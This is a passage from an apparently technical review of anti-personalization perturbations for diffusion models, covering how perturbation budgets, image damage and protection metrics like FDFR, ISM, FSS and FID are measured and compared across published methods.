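| 12/255 | Park and colleagues | 26.6 dB |
| 0.05 | Anti-DreamBooth; SEAL (if all pixels changed) | 26.0 dB |
| 16/255 | *CAT* | 24.1 dB |
| 0.5 | MYOPIA | 6.0 dB |

MYOPIA, in the last row, is a method for protecting photos of faces. Its cap is ten times that of Anti-DreamBooth, high enough for a pixel value to move halfway from black to white. A second control, based on an estimate of the just noticeable difference, keeps the actual changes far below the cap. In tests by Yang and colleagues, MYOPIA's protected photos had a PSNR of 34.4 dB, about the same as Anti-DreamBooth's, so the average squared change was nearly equal.

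### Why measured values are higher

Ye and colleagues compared eight methods. At a budget of 4/255, which allows a PSNR as low as 36.1 dB, PSNR ranged from 38.4 to 41.5 dB. At 16/255, which allows a PSNR as low as 24.1 dB, it ranged from 27.1 to 29.0 dB, so the root mean square change was 9 to 11 levels out of the allowed 16.

One reason is that many values never reach the limit, because the gradient for a pixel value can change sign between rounds and push it back. If the final changes were spread evenly between $-b$ and $b$, PSNR would be 4.8 dB above the minimum. Values close to black or white also have less room to change. A pixel value of 250 in a white shirt, for example, can rise by only 5 levels.

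Methods also differ in how much of the budget they use, and this share can change with the budget. Going from 4/255 to 16/255 lowers the minimum possible PSNR by 12 dB. The measured PSNR fell by 9.6 dB for FSGM, the simpler version of Anti-DreamBooth, and by 14.0 dB for MetaCloak. FSGM had the second-lowest PSNR of the eight methods at the small budget and the highest at the large one. Ye and colleagues moved values by one level per step at both budgets, so a value needs at least 4 steps in the same direction to reach the smaller limit and 16 to reach the larger one. This may help explain why FSGM used a smaller share of the larger budget, but it cannot explain why MetaCloak used a larger share.

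### Two pixel scales

How much change a budget allows depends on the scale of the pixel values. Image files store whole levels from 0 to 255. Some programs rescale these to run from 0 to 1, but Stable Diffusion's encoder takes values from −1 to 1. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of 0.05 × 255 = 12.75 levels on the scale from 0 to 1, but only half that, about 6.4 levels, on the scale from −1 to 1, because that scale is twice as wide.

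Fractions such as 12/255 have the same problem, even though 12/255 looks like 12 levels. If a program applies 12/255 to values between −1 and 1, it allows a change of 6 levels.

Written descriptions can leave the scale of a budget unclear. Zheng and colleagues give Anti-DreamBooth's budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another, while Le and colleagues, who developed it, state 0.05. ACE's budget of 4/255 is also ambiguous. Its published algorithm clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 255, but the stated step size is 0.005. On that scale, 200 steps would change a value by at most one level, so the program must use a different scale, and 4/255 could mean either 4 levels or 2.

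PSNR can help check which scale the program used. If the measured PSNR is below the minimum for one scale, the program cannot have used that scale. A PSNR far above the minimum is weaker evidence against that scale, because the program could have left most of its budget unused. This is unlikely, however, when it takes many more steps than it needs to reach the limit.

| Test | Stated budget | Measured PSNR | Minimum, scale 0 to 1 | Minimum, scale −1 to 1 |
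|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond User-Side Defenses* | 2/255 | 45.1 dB | 42.1 dB | 48.1 dB |
| Ye and colleagues, eight methods | 4/255 | 38.4–41.5 dB | 36.1 dB | 42.1 dB |
| Ye and colleagues, eight methods | 16/255 | 27.1–29.0 dB | 24.1 dB | 30.1 dB |
| Le and colleagues, Anti-DreamBooth | 0.01 | 48.7 dB | 40.0 dB | 46.0 dB |
| Le and colleagues, Anti-DreamBooth | 0.05 | 34.6 dB | 26.0 dB | 32.0 dB |
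| Le and colleagues, Anti-DreamBooth | 0.15 | 26.0 dB | 16.5 dB | 22.5 dB |
| Yang and colleagues, Anti-DreamBooth | 0.05 | 34.5 dB | 26.0 dB | 32.0 dB |
| Yang and colleagues, Mist | 0.05 | 28.6 dB | 26.0 dB | 32.0 dB |
| Park and colleagues, nine existing methods | 12/255 | 34.6–35.6 dB | 26.6 dB | 32.6 dB |

The first three rows rule out the scale from −1 to 1, so their budgets are true counts of levels. The measured PSNR in these rows is 2.3 to 5.4 dB above the minimum, which gives an idea of the normal margin.

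Le and colleagues tested five budgets between 0.01 and 0.15. The margins would be 8.0 to 9.5 dB if their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and 1.9 to 3.5 dB if the values ran from −1 to 1. Ye and colleagues' results for the same alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth give margins of 2.3 and 3.1 dB, which fit the −1 to 1 range. Anti-DreamBooth's 0.05 is therefore probably about 6 levels, half of what the same number meant in Ghazanfari and colleagues' attacks on LPIPS. This is an inference from the arithmetic and could be checked against the official code.

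### A comparison with unequal budgets

The comparison by Yang and colleagues appears to mix the two scales. They define pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and, for a fair comparison, set the budget to 0.05 for every method except MYOPIA. But PSNR is 5.9 dB lower for Mist than for Anti-DreamBooth, close to the 6 dB drop that doubling the budget would produce. Mist's PSNR is 28.6 dB, whereas a cap of 6.4 levels would keep it at 32.0 dB or higher. Anti-DreamBooth's 34.5 dB nearly matches the 34.6 dB that its developers measured on photos from the same face dataset.

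The step sizes also suggest different scales. Yang and colleagues list a step of 1 for Mist and 0.005 for Anti-DreamBooth. A step of 1 makes sense for values from 0 to 255, but on a scale from 0 to 1, a single step would take a value from black to white. They took the remaining settings from each method's official code, so each program most likely applied the budget on its own scale, which would have let Mist change the photos twice as much.

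SEAL also seems to have had the larger cap. Changing only 5% of the pixels raises the minimum PSNR by 13 dB, to 39.0 dB for a cap of 12.75 levels and 45.1 dB for a cap of 6.4. SEAL's measured PSNR was 41.1 dB, which is possible only under the larger cap.

Other comparisons show no such gap between Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. *DLADiff* (2025) applied the same bound to both and measured 34.6 dB for Mist and 34.5 dB for Anti-DreamBooth. In tests by Ye and colleagues at 4/255, Mist had an LPIPS of 0.067 and the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth had 0.121. Yang and colleagues found the reverse order, with 0.38 for Mist and 0.21 for Anti-DreamBooth. Mist's doubled budget in that comparison probably caused most of its apparently greater damage, and it also makes it hard to compare how well the two methods protect.

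Park and colleagues seem to have used a scale from −1 to 1 throughout, which would make their budget of 12/255 a cap of 6 levels rather than 12. With a cap of 12 levels, the margins from the comparison of eight methods would predict a PSNR of about 29 to 32 dB, but the nine existing methods scored 34.6 to 35.6 dB on faces. With a cap of 6 levels, their margins would be a normal 2 to 3 dB. The supplement gives the step sizes for these methods on the scale from −1 to 1 but doesn't say whether the budget uses the same scale. If it does, 12/255 is a tighter limit than 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost the same as Anti-DreamBooth's 0.05.

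Subtracting the clean image from the protected one and taking the largest difference gives the actual maximum change in levels. This works only if both files use a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression adds changes of its own. These files store levels as whole numbers, so a cap of 6.4 would appear as 6.

### Equal limits can look different

Even when two perturbations have the same limit in levels, one can be much easier to see. Changing every value in a photo by 4 levels makes the photo slightly brighter if all values rise, but adds fine grain if the direction alternates from pixel to pixel. If the direction alternates between blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the blocks may show up as faint tiles on smooth skin.

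Two changes that count equally against the budget can also look different because of how they combine colours. Raising red, green and blue by 4 levels each makes a patch slightly brighter, while raising red and blue by 4 levels and lowering green by 4 gives it a slight magenta tint.

Zheng and colleagues show photos protected by ACE and by Anti-DreamBooth at 4/255. They describe both sets as close to the originals, but find ACE's perturbations smoother and less visible. Xu and colleagues warn that methods that pull images towards a fixed pattern, including ACE, Mist and PhotoGuard, may leave visible traces of it in the protected photo, and that a skilled person could use these traces to help remove the protection. The two views are compatible, since a smooth pattern can be faint and still recognizable. But each group was judging its own method against a competitor's, and neither reports asking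 viewers which protected photos looked more altered.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, also found unequal visual differences under the same cap. Their method, AntiPure, is meant to withstand purification (processing that removes a perturbation's effect), and it had the lowest LPIPS of the methods they compared. AntiPure concentrates on fine detail within small patches, partly because changes to fine detail affect an image's content less. This may account for the low LPIPS, but AntiPure also targets the model that does the purifying, whereas most of the other methods disturb Stable Diffusion, including its encoder.

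Methods with the same budget can also change different shares of the pixels. *VeilLens* (2026), which deals with privacy in street photos rather than fine-tuning, compares two methods at 8/255. GeoShield changed 99.3% of the pixels and had 7.7 times the LPIPS of MM-PGD, which changed 61.3%. *VeilLens* attributes the LPIPS gap to the share of changed pixels, but GeoShield changed only 1.6 times as many, so other differences probably contributed. GeoShield ran for 100 steps and MM-PGD for 20, so GeoShield had more steps to push changes to the limit. GeoShield also targets a group of image-recognition networks, and this kind of attack may raise LPIPS more than it raises visibility.

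How visible a perturbation is also depends on the picture. In the tests by Park and colleagues, PhotoGuard's perturbations had almost the same PSNR on faces and on artworks, at 34.6 and 34.3 dB. But LPIPS was 0.226 on the faces and only 0.115 on the artworks, perhaps because brushwork hides grain better than skin does. Among the existing methods, LPIPS on faces ranged from 0.174 to 0.240, although all had the same budget and their PSNR values were within 1 dB of each other.

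Park and colleagues therefore considered damage to the photos as well as the budget when they compared their method with the others. At full strength, their method damaged face photos more than any of the nine existing methods, with a PSNR of 33.6 dB and an LPIPS of 0.244. They also tested a weaker perturbation, which had a PSNR of 35.1 dB and an LPIPS of 0.191, both within the range of the existing methods.

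## How is the protection itself measured?

Researchers test protection by comparing pictures from a generator fine-tuned on protected images with pictures from one fine-tuned on clean images. The result depends partly on which measure they use, and the same pictures can count as a success by one measure and a failure by another.

### The standard experiment

Most tests use photos from CelebA-HQ (30,000 high-resolution photos of celebrities) or VGGFace2 (3.3 million photos of 9,131 people), or paintings from WikiArt, a collection sorted by artist. Le and colleagues chose 50 people from each face collection and 12 photos of each person. They protected four photos, used four clean ones for the surrogate model, and kept the other four clean for tests in which the stranger has both protected and clean photos. They cropped and resized the photos to 512 by 512 pixels, then trained a separate DreamBooth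 model for each person, which took 15 minutes each.

Later papers keep this outline but change the details. *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models* (Wan, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests more prompts because its method, PAP, is meant to work against any prompt. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests HAA, a method designed to make the generated images ugly, especially the faces.

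| Test | Subjects per collection | Base model | Fine-tuning | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 50 people | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DreamBooth including text encoder, 1,000 steps, 2 pictures per step | 30 for each of 2 prompts |
| Wan and colleagues | 50 people or 5 artists | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DreamBooth, 1,000 steps, 4 pictures per step | 10 prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 people | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DreamBooth including text encoder, 1,000 steps, 4 pictures per step | 32 for each of 4 prompts |
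| Park and colleagues | 20 people or artists | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LoRA of rank 4, text encoder frozen, 300 steps | 16 per subject |

The same number of steps can involve different amounts of training. With four photos and 1,000 steps, the model trains on each photo about 500 times if each step uses two photos, and 1,000 times if it uses four.

### Is there a face, and whose is it?

The face detection failure rate (FDFR) is the share of generated images in which a detector finds no face. The detector gives each possible face a confidence score, so the rate depends on the cut-off. Park and colleagues require a confidence of 0.9 and first add a 25% border around the image, which should help the detector with faces that fill the frame. FDFR doesn't show whose face the detector found. In Le and colleagues' tests on VGGFace2, even models trained on clean photos had an FDFR of 7% with the prompt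 used in training and 21% with "a dslr portrait of sks person".

Identity score matching (ISM) uses only the images in which the detector finds a face. ArcFace, a face recognition network, turns each face into a list of numbers called an embedding. ISM is the average cosine similarity between these embeddings and the average embedding of the person's clean photos. A perfect match would score 1, but even models trained on clean VGGFace2 photos reached only 0.63. Because ISM leaves out images without a detected face, it can stay high when the detector finds no face in nine images out of ten, if the tenth is a good likeness.

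Park and colleagues therefore combine the two measures:

$$\mathrm{FSS}=(1-\mathrm{FDFR})\times\mathrm{ISM}$$

FSS gives the average similarity if every image without a face counts as zero. On VGGFace2, the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth raised FDFR from 0.07 to 0.63 and lowered ISM from 0.63 to 0.33. FSS therefore fell from 0.59 to 0.12, a much larger drop than in ISM alone.

FSS has a limitation too, because it doesn't show how similarity varies from image to image. A score of 0.30 can mean that every image slightly resembles the person, or that half the images have a similarity of 0.60 and the rest show no face. The second outcome is worse for the person in the photos, because a stranger who fine-tunes a model on them can generate more images and keep the best ones.

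Wang and colleagues say that they also count images without a face as zero, but their numbers don't fit this rule. In one test of HAA, the detector found no faces, yet the average similarity was 0.003 instead of zero. In another test, with ordinary image noise, it found faces in 46.9% of the images and the average similarity was 0.476. Under the rule, those faces would need an average similarity above 1, which is impossible. Perhaps the detection rates and the similarity scores come from different detectors.

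### Settings that change the result

Three papers tested the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth on CelebA-HQ with nearly the same stated budget and the prompt used in training, but their results differ considerably.

| Test | FDFR, clean → protected | Face similarity, clean → protected |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 10% → 31% | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0% → 25% | 0.50 → 0.33 |
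| Park and colleagues | 2.5% → 5% | 0.45 → 0.33 |

In Park and colleagues' test, the perturbation hardly ever removed the face. They used LoRA, an older base model, fewer training steps and a frozen text encoder, so the table doesn't show which of these choices mattered. LoRA alone is unlikely to be the reason, because FDFR rose from 6% to 64% when Le and colleagues used it on VGGFace2. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the LoRA rank or of training the text encoder.

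The results for textual inversion, which learns only a code for a new word, also conflict. With the same version of Anti-DreamBooth, Le and colleagues detected no face in 43% of the generated images on VGGFace2, while Wang and colleagues detected a face in every image on CelebA-HQ.

Wan and colleagues varied how long they fine-tuned a model on paintings protected with PAP. As training increased from 500 to 2,000 steps, the similarity of the generated images to the artist's work rose only from 0.55 to 0.60. A model trained on clean paintings for the usual 1,000 steps reached 0.77. Longer training therefore recovered little of the style in this test.

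Results also depend on which people are included in the test. Ye and colleagues found that results varied strongly from person to person, and attribute this mainly to the training photos. Among 50 people with clean photos, the quality of the generated images correlated with the quality of the training photos (r = 0.615 on BRISQUE, described below). A few people with poor photos can therefore change the average in a test of ten people. Testing every method on the same people reduces this problem, and Park and colleagues also use the same random seeds for every method.

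### How good do the images look?

Several measures score the quality of a generated image without checking whom it shows, so a sharp picture of the wrong person can get a high score. One of them, SER-FIQ, which Le and colleagues call SER-FQA, rates how useful a face picture would be for recognition. It switches off random parts of a recognition network and checks how much the embedding changes.

BRISQUE works on any picture and needs no original for comparison. It predicts a quality rating from statistics of local brightness and contrast. Higher scores mean worse quality, so most papers treat a higher score as a sign of protection. Wan and colleagues state the opposite direction in their appendix but use the usual one in their main results.

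Wang and colleagues measure protection partly with ImageReward, a model trained on people's choices between generated pictures. Their method, HAA, lowers the score of a reward model they trained on the same choices. A low ImageReward score therefore partly confirms that the optimization worked, much as a low LPIPS does for Glaze. Their figures for face detection and similarity are better evidence of protection.

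Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network turns each image into 2,048 feature values. The program then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these values for the generated set ($g$) and the real set ($r$):

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

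A higher FID means that the sets differ more, which researchers in this field count as stronger protection. Sixteen images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix of this size, so Park and colleagues pool the 320 images of all 20 subjects and compare them with about 5,000 clean images that exclude all the test subjects. Their FID therefore shows whether the output looks like ordinary face photos, but not whether it resembles the right person.

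FID also depends on the prompt. For models that Wang and colleagues trained on clean CelebA-HQ photos, changing only the prompt from "a photo of sks person" to one that had the person look at a mirror raised FID from 112 to 233.

Ye and colleagues also report PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, for generated images. This comparison is not very informative because a generated picture has a different pose and background from any photo of the person. PSNR was 9.2 dB for models trained on clean photos and between 8.2 and 8.9 dB for all eight protection methods on VGGFace2.

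### Measures based on CLIP, and artistic style

CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give pictures and their captions similar embeddings. Papers use it in three ways, sometimes under similar names:

- CLIP-SIM or CLIP-I compares a generated image with the real images of the subject. Lower values mean stronger protection.
- A text-to-image score compares the generated image with the prompt. It drops if the output is a mess, but an image that follows the prompt and shows somebody else can score well.
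- CLIP-IQA judges quality by comparing the image with opposite descriptions such as "good photo" and "bad photo".

CLIP-SIM measures subject matter and style together. For paintings, Park and colleagues add CSD, which uses a network trained to recognize style. The two can disagree slightly. With AdvDM, CSD fell from 0.379 to 0.359, a sign of weak protection, while CLIP-SIM rose from 0.774 to 0.781. A low CSD also doesn't distinguish a good picture in another style from a meaningless texture.

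### Conflicting scores

Ye and colleagues use the usual definition of CLIP-IQA, in which a high score means good quality, so they treat a lower score as stronger protection. On VGGFace2, the score was 0.86 for models trained on clean photos and between 0.53 and 0.78 for the eight protection methods. Xu and colleagues instead treat a higher score as lower quality and therefore stronger protection. With LoRA and DreamBooth on CelebA-HQ, their score rose from 21.3 without protection to 31.8 with their best method.

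If both papers use the same formula, one of them has the direction wrong. Xu and colleagues may instead measure how well the image matches a negative description, which would reverse the scale. Their other measures show some protection, with ISM falling from 0.69 to 0.51 and FDFR rising from 0.5% to 10%. For AdvDM, however, their CLIP-IQA also rose, from 21.3 to 24.0, while ISM rose from 0.69 to 0.76. The faces matched the real person better than those from the unprotected photos, so by ISM the protection failed.

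BRISQUE is also inconsistent. Le and colleagues found that the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth raised the score on VGGFace2 from 15.6 to 36.4, which means much worse generated images. In tests by Ye and colleagues on the same collection, the score improved from 9.8 to 6.2 with that method, to 3.2 with AdvDM, and to −3.2 with FSGM, the simpler version of Anti-DreamBooth.

LIQE, a quality score learned from human ratings, shows the opposite for the same output. It fell from 2.92 for clean-trained models to 1.04 for AdvDM and 1.03 for FSGM, close to the bottom of its scale. The perturbations may leave a sharp, fine pattern in the generated images whose statistics resemble natural detail, which would make the BRISQUE scores misleading. Ye and colleagues report no identity measure, so their results can't show how well any of the eight methods prevents a model from reproducing a person's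 likeness.

Their results also depend on the choice of control. Models trained on clean images have an FID of 200 in the main comparison, which averages four budgets, but 283 in the appendix's breakdown by budget. At the smallest budget, all eight methods exceed 200 but five fall below 283, so those five provide some protection only when compared with the first control.

Park and colleagues report both kinds of measure for the same face images, and the two conflict. With SDS, BRISQUE rose from 14.4 to 22.8, so the images looked worse, but FSS rose from 0.443 to 0.498, so they resembled the person more. With Anti-DreamBooth, BRISQUE fell to 10.0 and FSS fell to 0.311. Ranking the two methods by BRISQUE therefore puts SDS first, even though FSS shows that it protected the person less.

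### Ugly but recognizable

Many of these conflicts arise because image quality and identity can change independently. Le and colleagues show the extremes in two tests on VGGFace2. In one, they heavily compressed the protected photos before fine-tuning. In the other, they fine-tuned with the caption "a dslr portrait of sks person" and then generated images with the prompt "a photo of sks person".

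| Training images | FDFR | ISM | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photos, usual caption | 7% | 0.63 | 15.6 |
| Protected photos, heavily compressed | 9% | 0.58 | 43.9 |
| Protected photos, different caption | 7% | 0.15 | 17.3 |

After compression, the generated images were ugly but still showed the right person, which is a success by BRISQUE but a near-complete failure by FDFR and ISM. With the different caption, the model produced clean pictures of faces that didn't match the person, so the protection succeeded by ISM but hardly at all by BRISQUE. Le and colleagues give no result for unperturbed photos with that caption, so the mismatch may come partly from the change of prompt rather than from the perturbation.

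Whether a distorted but recognizable image counts as successful protection depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A fake news photo has to look real, so visible distortion may be enough to make it useless. But a humiliating picture full of artefacts can still hurt the victim if people recognize them. Park and colleagues argue that a degraded image still exposes the subject if the person remains recognizable, while Le and colleagues count severe distortion alone as success.

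A person's likeness can survive even when image quality drops. Wang and colleagues compared HAA with ordinary distortions, including blur and noise, at about the same LPIPS. With Gaussian blur, the ImageReward score fell from 0.60 to −0.27, but the detector still found a face in every image. The similarity was 0.38, compared with 0.50 for clean-trained models and 0.12 for HAA.

Le and colleagues also asked 40 participants to judge generated images. For each of 50 people from VGGFace2, they trained one model on clean photos and one on photos protected with the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth, then generated six images with each model. Participants counted how many of the six were of good quality and how many showed the correct person.

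| Average count out of 6 | Clean photos | Protected photos |
|---|---|---|
| Good quality | 4.72 | 0.42 |
| Correct identity | 3.70 | 1.16 |

The protection thus reduced quality more than recognizability. Even if every good-quality image showed the right person, an average of at least 0.74 of every six images were recognizable without being good. About one protected image in five still showed the right person, and a stranger who generates many images needs only a few that do. The participants probably didn't know the people in the photos, and friends or relatives might recognize a distorted face more often.

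### Prompts that the defender did not expect

Le and colleagues computed their perturbations with the prompt "a photo of sks person" and also generated images with an unseen prompt, "a dslr portrait of sks person". They concluded that the protection still worked well, but the results are more mixed when their FDFR and ISM are combined into FSS. The last two columns show how much of the clean-trained model's score remained after protection.

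| Base model and photos | FSS, training prompt | FSS, unseen prompt | Left, training prompt | Left, unseen prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, VGGFace2 | 0.59 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.07 | 21% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, CelebA-HQ | 0.61 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.26 | 56% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, VGGFace2 | 0.46 → 0.06 | 0.42 → 0.23 | 13% | 55% |

The protection carried over fully in the first case, but became much weaker in the other two. In the third, FDFR was 71% with the training prompt and only 11% with the unseen one, compared with 7% for a clean-trained model. (These values multiply two published averages, so they may differ slightly from an FSS computed person by person.)

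Wan and colleagues tested ten prompts, including requests for a caricature and a cyberpunk picture, and argue that earlier methods fail on unseen prompts. For Anti-DreamBooth on CelebA-HQ, BRISQUE rose by 18.9 with the training prompt but only 1.3 with "a realistic painting of sks person". The text-to-image score fell from 0.48 to 0.19 with the training prompt but rose from 0.25 to 0.30 for an impressionistic picture.

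This is good evidence that the damage to the images depends on the prompt, but weaker evidence about identity, because neither score measures whose face appears. PAP addresses the dependence on the prompt by computing the perturbation for many variations of the prompt's embedding instead of for a single prompt. Averaged over the ten prompts, the CLIP similarity between the generated images and the real photos was 0.55 with PAP, 0.64 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.78 without protection.

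Wang and colleagues found no consistent loss of protection across four prompts. On CelebA-HQ, models trained on images protected with Anti-DreamBooth kept between 57% and 73% of the clean-trained models' face similarity, with the training prompt in the middle of this range. Replacing the rare word "sks" with "t@t" had a larger effect on their own method, HAA, raising face similarity from 0.12 to 0.32.

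### When some of the photos are clean

A stranger may also find a few photos that the owner never protected. Both Le and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested this case by replacing protected photos with clean ones while keeping the training set at four photos. The table again combines FDFR and ISM into FSS for the results from Le and colleagues.

| Clean photos out of four | Anti-DreamBooth on VGGFace2, FSS | HAA on CelebA-HQ, face similarity |
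|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

A single clean photo nearly doubled the score for Anti-DreamBooth and more than doubled it for HAA. Le and colleagues say their defence is still effective when half the photos are protected, but the generated images had then recovered 64% of the clean-trained model's FSS. Their BRISQUE was still 29.0, well above the clean value of 15.6, so the images remained visibly worse even though much of the likeness had returned. With three clean photos, Anti-DreamBooth had almost no effect on FSS.

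## How much protection does more visible damage buy?

A larger perturbation budget usually gives stronger protection but damages the photo more. Testing a method at several budgets produces a curve that shows how protection changes with damage. The steeper the curve, the more protection the owner gains from a small increase in damage, and where it is flat, the owner gains almost none. Methods should be compared at the same level of damage, because two methods with the same budget can damage a photo by different amounts.

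### Anti-DreamBooth at five budgets

In 2023, Le and colleagues published data for such a curve, testing the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth at five budgets. In the table, FSS again combines face detection and face similarity (ISM), so lower values mean stronger protection. All columns except the last show results on VGGFace2.

| Budget | PSNR | LPIPS | FDFR | ISM | FSS | FSS on CelebA-HQ |
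|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 7% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 48.7 dB | 0.01 | 8% | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 | 38.4 dB | 0.12 | 44% | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 34.6 dB | 0.21 | 63% | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 28.8 dB | 0.40 | 76% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 26.0 dB | 0.50 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

On VGGFace2, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.03 produces more than half of the total drop in FSS and increases LPIPS by only 0.11. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 more than doubles LPIPS and lowers PSNR by 8.6 dB, but reduces FSS by just another 0.09.

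On CelebA-HQ, FSS falls most steeply at larger budgets than on VGGFace2. At a budget of 0.03, the generated images still have 86% of the unprotected FSS, and three quarters of the total drop occurs between 0.03 and 0.10. The same pattern appears with the simpler version of Anti-DreamBooth. Le and colleagues suggest that CelebA-HQ photos vary less in pose and quality, which weakens the combined effect of their perturbations. An owner who picked 0.03 because of the VGGFace2 results would therefore get little protection for photos like those in CelebA-HQ.

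Image quality drops at smaller budgets than likeness does. On VGGFace2, the smallest budget, an LPIPS of 0.01, made the generated images much uglier but did not hide who was in them. BRISQUE rose from 15.6 to 33.0, close to its highest value of 37.3, while ISM hardly changed. On CelebA-HQ, BRISQUE rose by only 3 points at that budget and reached 34.3 at 0.03.

*CoPSAM*, a perturbation method that targets the layers linking the picture to the text, has no such steep section. In *Privacy Protection in Personalized Diffusion Models via Targeted Cross-Attention Adversarial Attack* (2024), its ISM falls fairly steadily, from 0.61 at 4/255 to 0.50 at 8/255 and 0.36 at 16/255. The detector still found a face in 95% of the images at the largest budget, so almost all of the protection came from lower similarity. With Anti-DreamBooth on VGGFace2, much of the protection came from images in which the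 detector found no face.

### Equal budgets, unequal damage

Ye and colleagues tested eight methods at budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They took 50 people from VGGFace2 and 50 artists from WikiArt, with four images to protect and four clean reference images for each. They then used the same DreamBooth training on all the perturbed images.

On VGGFace2, raising the budget from the smallest to the largest lowered the average PSNR from about 40 to 28 dB and raised LPIPS from 0.06–0.12 to 0.39–0.46. Each increase added less protection than the one before. Averaged over the eight methods, FID rose from 200 without protection to 283, 351, 395 and 416 as the budget grew, so the first 4 levels of budget added 83 points and the last 4 added 21.

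This average also explains the second control value in the appendix, an FID of 283 for "clean" images. Each of the eight scores in that row equals the eight methods' average at 4/255, so the row is almost certainly mislabelled and the correct control is 200. All eight methods gave some protection as measured by FID, even at the smallest budget.

The ranking by visible damage changes with the budget. At 4/255, MetaCloak damages the photos least and SimAC ranks sixth by all four measures (PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and colour difference). At 16/255, SimAC does the least damage by LPIPS and FSGM does the least by the other three measures, while MetaCloak drops to sixth by LPIPS.

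Ye and colleagues state in their conclusion that SimAC is especially hard to see at low budgets. Their table contradicts this, and their discussion of the results ranks MetaCloak as the least visible at 4/255. They may have confused visibility with protection, since SimAC has the highest FID at that budget.

The next table puts damage and protection side by side for five of the methods.

| Method | LPIPS at 4/255 | FID at 4/255 | LPIPS at 16/255 | FID at 16/255 |
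|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCloak | 0.064 | 275 | 0.444 | 449 |
| Mist | 0.067 | 285 | 0.430 | 439 |
| SimAC | 0.089 | 324 | 0.389 | 393 |
| FSGM | 0.120 | 280 | 0.412 | 362 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, alternating | 0.121 | 289 | 0.463 | 417 |

Some methods give similar or better protection than others with less visible damage. At 4/255, SimAC has a higher FID than the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth and a lower LPIPS, so it gives more protection with less damage. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth have nearly the same FID, but Anti-DreamBooth's LPIPS is almost twice as high.

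SimAC and MetaCloak are harder to compare because the method that protects photos more also damages them more. That method is SimAC at 4/255 and MetaCloak at 16/255. Comparing them at equal budgets doesn't show which protects more for the same damage. That would require adjusting one budget until both methods had the same LPIPS.

### Matching damage or protection

Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, object to comparisons at a fixed strength for this reason. They adjust each method's strength until the protection is about equal, then compare the damage. Their method, IMPASTO, is an add-on that makes other methods' perturbations less noticeable. The table shows its effect on PhotoGuard for paintings. DISTS measures damage (lower is better), and FID measures protection.

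| Version | DISTS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, same strength as IMPASTO | 0.212 | 299 |
| PhotoGuard, reduced strength | 0.181 | 278 |
| PhotoGuard with IMPASTO | 0.157 | 281 |

At equal strength, IMPASTO seems to lower DISTS by 0.055, but it also weakens the protection. Compared with the version of PhotoGuard that protects about equally well, it lowers DISTS by 0.024. More than half of the apparent reduction therefore came from weaker protection, and PhotoGuard could have achieved that part by lowering its strength.

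The opposite approach is to match the visible damage and compare the protection. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) does this for perturbations computed separately for each image and for a single perturbation shared by all images. Visible damage, as measured by DISTS, was almost the same, at 0.221 for the separate perturbations and 0.222 for the shared one. The separate perturbations protected better, with an FID of 227.6 compared with 207.6.

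### One budget for every artwork

The choice between equal budgets and equal damage can reverse a ranking. The clearest example comes from Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, who protected 300 artworks with six methods at nine budgets from 2/255 to 18/255. They fine-tuned a separate LoRA on each protected artwork and scored the protection as

$$s=\frac{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{protected}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{base}}}$$

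Each $S$ is the average similarity between the artwork and images generated by one of three models: one fine-tuned on the clean artwork, one fine-tuned on the protected artwork, and the base model without fine-tuning. A score of 0 means the perturbation had no effect on the imitation, and 1 means fine-tuning on the protected artwork brought the model no closer to the artwork's style.

Five raters then looked at examples and chose the score at which about half of the generated images had lost the style or were too distorted to use. For the style measure CSD, the median choice was 0.40, with individual choices ranging from 0.35 to 0.60. An artwork "passes" if its score reaches the median choice. This is a modest standard, since about half of the generated images may still be usable imitations.

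Kang and colleagues compared two simple ways to set the budget when every artwork gets the same method. The first gives every artwork the same budget. The second gives each artwork the largest budget that keeps its LPIPS below a common limit, so a busy painting gets a larger budget than a flat illustration. The table shows the share of artworks that pass according to CSD.

| What the two strategies have in common | Same budget for all | Same LPIPS limit for all |
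|---|---|---|
| Average budget of 6/255 | 80% | 76% |
| Average budget of 8/255 | 88% | 88% |
| Average LPIPS of 0.10 | 69% | 86% |
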